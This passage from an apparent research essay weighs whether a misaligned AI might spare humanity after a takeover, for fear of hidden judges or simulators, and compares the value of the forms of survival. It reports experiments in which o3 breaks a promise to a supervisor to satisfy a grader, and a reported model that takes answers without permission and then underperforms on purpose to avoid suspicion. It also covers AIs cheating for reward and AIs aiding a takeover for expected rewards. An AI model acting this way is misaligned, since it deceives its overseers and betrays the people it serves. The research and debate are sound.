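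A further experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task above all else while the leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The earliest version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second. For the latest version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

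One selected example of the late version's reasoning is close to the scenario in this debate. The model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and wondered whether it was being tested on that. It decided that the grader would probably just run the code, so it made the promise and broke it. It had considered two possible judges and tried to satisfy the one it thought was more likely to be scoring it.

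Models can also manage appearances. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

To check their method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. On one point of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in a version of Kimi K2.5.

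These results make it more plausible that an AI would change how it treats people to suit a judge it cannot see. They are also mildly encouraging, because the late model became much more honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. But graders had rewarded o3 a very large number of times during training, while no hidden judge has ever rewarded an AI. The researchers also supplied the grader's preferences, whereas an AI after a takeover would have to infer a hidden judge's preferences. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and their method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else.

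That distinction strongly affects how long good conduct would last. A model of the second kind has no reason to keep satisfying graders once they can no longer affect what it cares about. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, that a model may behave badly where grading is absent or has lost its leverage, even if the grader was perfect. An AI that had stopped believing in simulators would be in that position.

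### Rewards from outside the training process

In February 2026 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research asked whether reward-seekers would respond to distant incentives, and two other Redwood essays from that year bear on the answer. One of them, *Fitness-Seekers*, describes an AI that wants a high score on its current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a single reward. It is unclear what this AI would do if it saw no sign of a reward, but it might quite plausibly act as though it were still in training, in case it is. This is a small-scale version of anthropic capture, with the developers as the simulators.

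Such an AI may care little about planets it would receive after the episode ends. If it thinks an episode lasts an hour, a promise about the next billion years is useful to it only if somebody scores it within that hour. Matolcsi's simulators could do that, but aliens who turn up 50 million years later could not. Distant judges could more easily influence an AI that cares about reward over longer periods, though they may not want it to be kind. Redwood Research mentions the speculative possibility that such an AI would help with a takeover because it expects the victorious AIs to reward it afterwards. The essay credits Joe Carlsmith with a related idea, that even an AI that cares only about the present might help if it believes a future AI is simulating it and will reward it for working towards a takeover. An AI that hidden judges can easily sway could therefore be more dangerous before a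 takeover, even if it would be gentler afterwards.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that AIs of this broad type often take very little to satisfy. Other misaligned AIs, or people trying to seize power, could win them over with small rewards, perhaps without breaking into the project that runs them. Humanity's descendants could offer such rewards too, but they would face the rival bidders Greenblatt described.

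An AI also has to believe the offer. Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", in which developers give an AI real control over its own training inside a sealed system to see whether it awards itself the highest score. The AI may well suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. If they do, it may learn to disbelieve the next honest test. After a takeover, an AI with that history might readily accept that somebody is watching it, but be much slower to believe that the watcher will reward it as offered.

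## Whether such a future would be worth having

An AI might believe the offer, keep its promise and leave people alive for a billion years. People would still disagree about whether this was a good outcome. Some would be glad that their families were alive, and others would mourn humanity's lost chance to settle 20 billion galaxies.

### The four forms compared

The table rates each form of survival on six criteria, assuming that the AI preserves real people wherever it says it does.

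| Criterion | Free survival | Confined survival | Stored brain scans | Simulated humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of people now alive | Yes, except those who die in the takeover | Those whom the AI shelters in time | Only if someone runs the scans, and even then disputed | Disputed for uploads; none for newly made people |
| Consent | Partial | Mostly lacking | Mostly lacking | Possible for uploads; impossible for newly made people |
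| Self-government | Yes, apart from the AI's veto | Limited, because the AI controls the air and food | None | Only if the owner of the hardware allows it |
| Children and new generations | Yes | As many as the habitat can hold | None while in storage | Possible |
| Capacity to grow | Moderate | Small | None while in storage | Large, if the owner allows it |
| Share of reachable resources | About $10^{-22}$, with the Sun | The same at most | Under $10^{-33}$ | Under $10^{-25}$ |

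The last row shows what humans would have. For free survival, this is far less than what the AI would lose. A year's delay loses the AI about 300 billion stars, and people get the use of one. After that loss, giving them a thousand more would make little difference to the AI. Matolcsi's schedule doesn't reward this, but a judge who wanted humanity to grow could easily add a reward. But people with a thousand stars could hide a laboratory near any of them.

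Nobody will have agreed to the takeover, so every form fails the test of consent to some degree. Free survival fails it least, because people can carry on with most of what they had already chosen. They also keep most of their self-government, but the AI's veto would be unlike any law they have now, because they could never repeal it. Many people would happily vote for a ban on rival AIs today, but after ten thousand years their descendants might have a good reason to build new minds and no way to do it.

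Simulated humans have the most room to grow per kilogram of matter. A town of uploads running a thousand times faster than a living brain would live through a thousand years of history every year. But whoever owns the hardware could pause the town, edit its inhabitants or delete it.

How well these people are doing depends partly on what makes a life go well. MacAskill (2025) distinguishes three accounts in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how to make good futures better. If wellbeing consists only of pleasant experience, simulated people in permanent bliss are doing extremely well. If it also includes goods such as knowledge and friendship, they may be missing a great deal, especially if the AI has lied to them about where they are. If it consists of getting what you want, the AI can make them well off by changing what they want. MacAskill warns that future people might shape their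 children's preferences until the children are satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". An AI that expects to be rewarded for keeping humans contented has a motive to do the same, so a judge can't rely on asking the inhabitants whether they are happy.

One low score in the table could greatly reduce the value of the whole future. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, so one bad factor could ruin it, much as severe depression can spoil a life that is otherwise going very well. If a shelter scores 0.9 out of 1 on four criteria and 0.1 on self-government, the average of its scores is 0.74, but their product is less than 0.07.

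### One star in ten sextillion

If humanity's share of resources is one of the factors in a future's value, every form of survival is worth almost nothing. This is close to Soares's position. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he allows that humanity might get an asteroid turned into a computer, an alien zoo or, with luck, a star. He cares far more about securing the rest of the universe "in the name of Fun", his word for everything that would make a future wonderful.

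MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of a future on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could realistically reach is 1. Any other future has value $v$ if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability $v$ of the best future and extinction otherwise. Total utilitarians add up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so on their view value grows roughly in proportion to resources. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way would then score one 20-billionth, and an ideal society around the Sun would score about $10^{-22}$.

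On this linear view, one chance in a sextillion ($10^{-21}$) of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than certain free survival. MacAskill admits that such rankings can seem fanatical. He adds that calling the gamble better doesn't commit anyone to taking it, since it may be wrong to run such risks with other people's lives.

Soares grades possible futures in an essay on why an amazing future requires superintelligence. The top grade requires at least 95% of the value the future could have had. Lower grades include, in descending order, a universe filled with lives about as good as those of fairly happy people today, futures worse than this but no worse than an empty universe, and futures worse than an empty universe. A free Earth surrounded by paperclips would get the same grade as paperclips with no Earth. The scale is useful for comparing plans for the whole universe but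 too coarse to compare the fates of the people on one planet.

A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they, their loved ones and their society will be killed than about who controls the universe. The commenter therefore thought it mattered whether warnings of near-certain death were accurate, just as climate activists shouldn't claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares agreed that many people profess such preferences when asked, but guessed that on reflection they would realise they were mistaken.

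He gave no evidence for this guess, and it would be hard to get any. MacAskill, who shares his interest in the very long term, thinks the commenter is right about what people care about today. He sees this as a reason to work on the long term, because so few others do. He divides the task into surviving, which means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and flourishing, which means making the future better if we survive. To illustrate, he supposes that we have an 80% chance of surviving and that the future will be 10% as good as it could be if we do. Eliminating the danger would then add 2% of the best possible value (0.2 × 0.1), and perfecting the futures in which we survive would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

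MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, so all four forms in the table are in the same category as extinction. If hidden judges could turn every failure into free survival, they would add only about $2 \times 10^{-23}$ on the linear view. But he also considers special obligations to people alive now, which he says generally favour work on survival.

Many people find both sides persuasive. In another discussion of whether AIs would spare humanity, one participant found the arithmetic convincing and thought that keeping so little was extremely close to losing everything. But he also felt very differently about all the stars exploding than about the Earth exploding, and he wasn't confident enough about morality to dismiss the difference.

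Christiano wants more than survival too. In his reply to Soares, he wrote that he cares a lot about humanity building an excellent and flourishing civilisation. He considered the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%, so he hadn't spent much time refining the estimate. He didn't say how much of the universe a flourishing civilisation needs. If a few thousand stars are enough, a generous AI could supply them, but a civilisation whose people can never rival the AI that guards them might still fall short of his hopes.

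Matolcsi gives weight to both common-sense and utilitarian views and refuses to choose between them. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he says that keeping the Earth and losing everything else would be a huge tragedy, and he wants people to keep trying to prevent takeovers in the ordinary way. He is impatient with anyone who warns parents that AI will kill their children but would decline to spend a billionth of the future's resources on saving them. He respects utilitarians who would decline, provided they say so openly. It is fair to ask for that openness, although someone can sincerely dread the deaths of children and still think that even more is at stake.

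### Value that levels off

Another way to defend a small future is to deny that value keeps growing with resources. One reader of Soares's 2022 critique thought two rooms holding a trillion people each were virtually the same as one room holding two trillion, since nobody can get to know more than a few hundred others. This reader would gladly take a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including loved ones, over a 1% chance of any future, however good, and a 99% chance of extinction.

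That choice puts the small utopia above 0.01 on MacAskill's scale, which is still far from 1 but at least $10^{20}$ times the linear score. If free survival is worth even a hundredth of the best possible future, it is well worth working to secure.

A second reader thought this confused two questions, whether I would enjoy someone's company and whether it is good that they exist. If a universe had two planets and no spaceships, and someone on the other planet were being tortured, I would want the torture to stop even though we would never meet. The first reader answered that having a button that stops the torture already connects the two people, and so does thinking about the victim. But nobody can think about a billion victims individually, so people would feel about as motivated to press a button that saves a million people as one that saves a billion. This seems right as psychology but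 is less attractive as a view about what matters, because it makes the second planet's importance depend on how well the first planet's inhabitants can pay attention.

MacAskill and Moorhouse find other problems with theories on which value levels off. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, it probably makes no practical difference. The universe is so large that humanity can add very little to whatever value it already contains, and over so small a range a curve that levels off is almost straight. To matter in practice, the limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes and be low enough for one solar system to come close to it.

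How the theory handles suffering also matters. Suppose we subtract misery from happiness before applying the limit. A future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would be about as good as extinction. Adding one happy solar system would raise its value almost to the maximum, which is hard to believe. We could avoid this by applying the limit to happiness alone and counting misery in full. But then one star's worth of misery, anywhere among the $10^{22}$ stars that the AI controls, could cancel most of the value of a happy Earth. A paperclip maximiser could produce that much misery by accident if its machines could suffer.

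They conclude that few plausible theories would rate a future confined to one solar system as close to the best. That is a problem for anyone who wants a complete theory of how good a universe is, but less of one for a mother who wants her children to live. She can give their survival great weight without a formula for valuing everything else.

### Whether a happy reserve is an existential catastrophe

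Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe" for events that ruin humanity's prospects, whether or not everyone dies. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares the usual definitions. Bostrom's covers either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". On either definition, an AI that permanently confined people to one solar system would normally cause an existential catastrophe, even if it made their lives pleasant.

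A free Earth would be an unusual existential catastrophe. Ord describes three kinds: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is locked into a terrible form with little or no value. A free Earth would have humans and a civilisation that need not be terrible, so it would be catastrophic only compared with what people could otherwise have had.

Simulated humans are another difficult case. According to Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord didn't mean to exclude successors to our species. Greaves goes further and says that being replaced by an AI without feelings need not be a catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create many beings with good lives. So an AI might preserve humanity's potential even if it killed everyone, as long as it then filled the galaxies with flourishing new people. It might also destroy that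 potential while carefully protecting all eight billion of us on Earth. The single simulated town that the AI would find easiest to run would help neither humanity's potential nor the people now on Earth.

Greaves thinks "potential" is best understood as expected value. If it meant the best future that is still possible, nothing could destroy it, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity. An archive of brain scans leaves a more serious chance that somebody will bring everyone back, and that chance should count according to how likely it is and how good the restored lives would be.

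On this approach, a takeover is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large enough fraction $\alpha$ of the expected value of humanity's future. Let $V_0$ be the expected value beforehand and $v$ the value of whatever the AI allows. The condition is

$$1 - \frac{v}{V_0} > \alpha$$

Greaves suggests 90% for $\alpha$, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose that before the takeover we have an equal chance of the best future and of extinction, so $V_0$ is 0.5. On the linear view, a takeover that ends in free survival removes practically all of this value. Someone who rates free survival at 0.4 would see a loss of only 20%, which is not an existential catastrophe on either threshold. Someone who rates it at 0.9 would have to call the takeover an improvement, at least if nobody died in it. The definition therefore can't settle the argument between Soares and his critics, because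 they would assign different values to free survival.

A small hope of escape doesn't make such a future much more worth having. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that people have a 1% chance of overthrowing, and still counts its arrival as a catastrophe. She also imagines a dictatorship that is secretly permanent, so people still reasonably hope for its fall. The catastrophe happens when the dictators take over, even if people don't yet know that their rule is permanent. Similarly, if an AI guarded the Earth very discreetly, people might spend centuries planning to settle the stars before learning that the stars were taken.

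People on a guarded Earth could not act on what they learned. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and work out what the best society would be. A guarded Earth would suit this well, because the AI would prevent disasters and people would have a billion years to talk. But if they concluded that the galaxies should be full of happy people, they would be too late, because the AI would already have filled the galaxies with paperclips.

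### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some people might have been better off if the AI had kept nothing, especially anyone whose scan went to the cruel buyers Wei Dai worries about. Greaves describes an extreme case in which a sadist creates so many tortured people in one century that their suffering is as bad as human extinction. They then die, and life returns to normal. She calls the case unrealistic and considers leaving it out of the definition because the harm isn't permanent. An archive of eight billion minds that anyone can copy would make that case much less far-fetched.

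Indifferent owners are probably a more common danger than cruel ones. They might run a restored engineer as a tool, wipe her memory at the end of each task and start again. MacAskill points out that this would be a serious loss even if the owned digital beings weren't miserable, because they could have had far better lives. It may also be wrong to own a person, even one who enjoys the work. On some theories in population ethics, a life adds value only if its wellbeing rises above a certain level, so huge numbers of happy but very short lives could make the world worse.

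Could someone reasonably refuse to be preserved? Consider a woman who expects either a kind buyer or a cruel one, and thinks that each would run her for the same length of time. Let $k$ be the probability that the buyer is kind, and suppose she counts a year of misery as heavily as $w$ years of happiness. She should refuse when

$$k < w\,(1-k)$$

Allowing for moral uncertainty, MacAskill roughly estimates that suffering should count 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. With a weight of ten, she should refuse unless she is at least 91% confident that the buyer will be kind. If the cruel buyer would run her for ten times as long as the kind one would, she would need to be 99% confident. There is some reason to expect more kind buyers than cruel ones, but nobody could be that sure about species they have never met. Refusing seems reasonable, but accepting also seems reasonable for someone who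 fears death more or expects better of aliens.

It would help a great deal if a person who agreed to be scanned could change her mind later. A living person on a free Earth has some control over whether to go on living, but a stored file has none, and an upload has only what its owner permits. An AI could give every upload a way to switch itself off, but a buyer could remove it. Refusing to be scanned protects a person only if the AI respects her refusal. If the AI's industry is about to make the planet unlivable, she will die unless there is a shelter. On a free Earth, where the AI can scan people at leisure, it would lose almost nothing by leaving out those who refused, and judges could reasonably insist that it do so.

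Some AIs might want terrible things for their own sake. Matolcsi would forbid any AI he rewards from torturing sentient beings on its new planets. He suggests a bigger bargain for an AI that planned to fill its universe with something horrifying. If it alters itself so that it can't do what its judges find most objectionable, they could give it far more than they would offer for sparing the Earth. Only this part of his proposal should appeal strongly to a total utilitarian, who would think preventing misery across $10^{22}$ stars matters vastly more than saving one planet.

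### What the judges give up

The same utilitarian would think the ordinary bargain very poor. In the earlier example, each successful civilisation has to give up at least 27 galaxies to save nine Earths, which is at least three galaxies, or about 300 billion stars, per Earth. All of those stars could have supported good lives but will be turned into paperclips.

On other views the bargain looks excellent. Some philosophers hold person-affecting views, on which roughly what matters is how things go for people who exist, not how many come to exist. On these views, an AI that killed eight billion people would do them great harm, but filling a galaxy with paperclips would take nothing from people who never come to exist. A civilisation whose happiness has levelled off would also barely notice the loss of 27 galaxies out of 20 billion.

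But even if the value of extra people levels off as their number grows, that doesn't automatically give survivors a reason to make sacrifices for a rescue. If they are already so numerous that a few billion more people would add nothing, saving a few billion on a distant Earth may add nothing either. The reader who preferred a small utopia saw a different reason to help, and would make a large sacrifice for faraway strangers who would do the same if their places were reversed. The rescue would then resemble Greenblatt's insurance pool, and it would appeal only to survivors who honour bargains they could safely ignore.

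### The people inside the tests

The judges might also harm people during the rescue. A convincing simulation needs a planet of humans for the AI to conquer. If a successful civilisation runs a thousand simulations to save nine real Earths, it puts eight trillion simulated people through a takeover to rescue 72 billion real ones, or about 110 for each person saved. If the simulated people are conscious, they will be as frightened as anyone else, and some of them will be killed.

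Matolcsi proposes that simulators do everything they can to ensure that every being they create is eventually happy to have been created. He prefers that they use unconscious imitations or volunteer actors. If the AI would see through these, he thinks the simulators should create conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough that even those who suffered badly end up grateful.

Each safeguard has limits. Volunteers who remembered that they were acting might reveal the test to an AI that could read their minds. If they forgot, they would suffer like everybody else, though they would have agreed to it beforehand. People who receive an afterlife would not have agreed to any of it. Parents also create children without their consent, but they don't usually plan for them to live through a catastrophe. A simulator with complete control over someone's mind could also produce gratitude directly,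 just as an AI could produce contentment in a reserve. Matolcsi's rule therefore works only if the gratitude comes from a good life and an honest account of what happened.

His fallback plan of using physical planets, which he thinks will be unnecessary, would make the problem much larger. Life would have to evolve there until it built AI. That would involve hundreds of millions of years of animals eating one another, followed by a human history of wars and plagues. His rule seems to require an afterlife for all those animals and people.

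The judges could reduce the harm by running fewer simulations. To an AI that simply maximises its expected resources, one simulation that offers 27,000 galaxies is as persuasive as a thousand that offer 27 each, and running only one would put eight billion people through the ordeal instead of eight trillion. But if one civilisation in ten succeeds and each of those runs only one simulation, the AI would put the chance that it was being tested at 10% instead of 99%. A young AI might ignore so small a chance, so if the judges run fewer simulations to avoid frightening people, they may persuade fewer AIs.

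Kind simulators can't avoid creating the AI itself. If they never created an AI with feelings, any AI that had feelings would know that its world was real and that it could kill people safely. Matolcsi therefore accepts that simulators have duties to the AI even if it refuses to cooperate, and says that it too should end up satisfied with having existed. This is hard to reconcile with his plan to switch off many of the AIs that only want to survive, including half of those that leave people free. He allows that simulators may not owe an AI eternal life, but an AI that wants only to go on existing is unlikely to be satisfied with less.

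Matolcsi also accepts that the argument that should convince the AI should convince us that we are probably in a simulation. He knows that he is conscious, which the AI cannot check. He takes this as some evidence that he isn't in exactly the kind of test he proposes, because he would probably avoid creating conscious humans for it. The evidence is weak, since the simulators may have decided they could compensate us afterwards.
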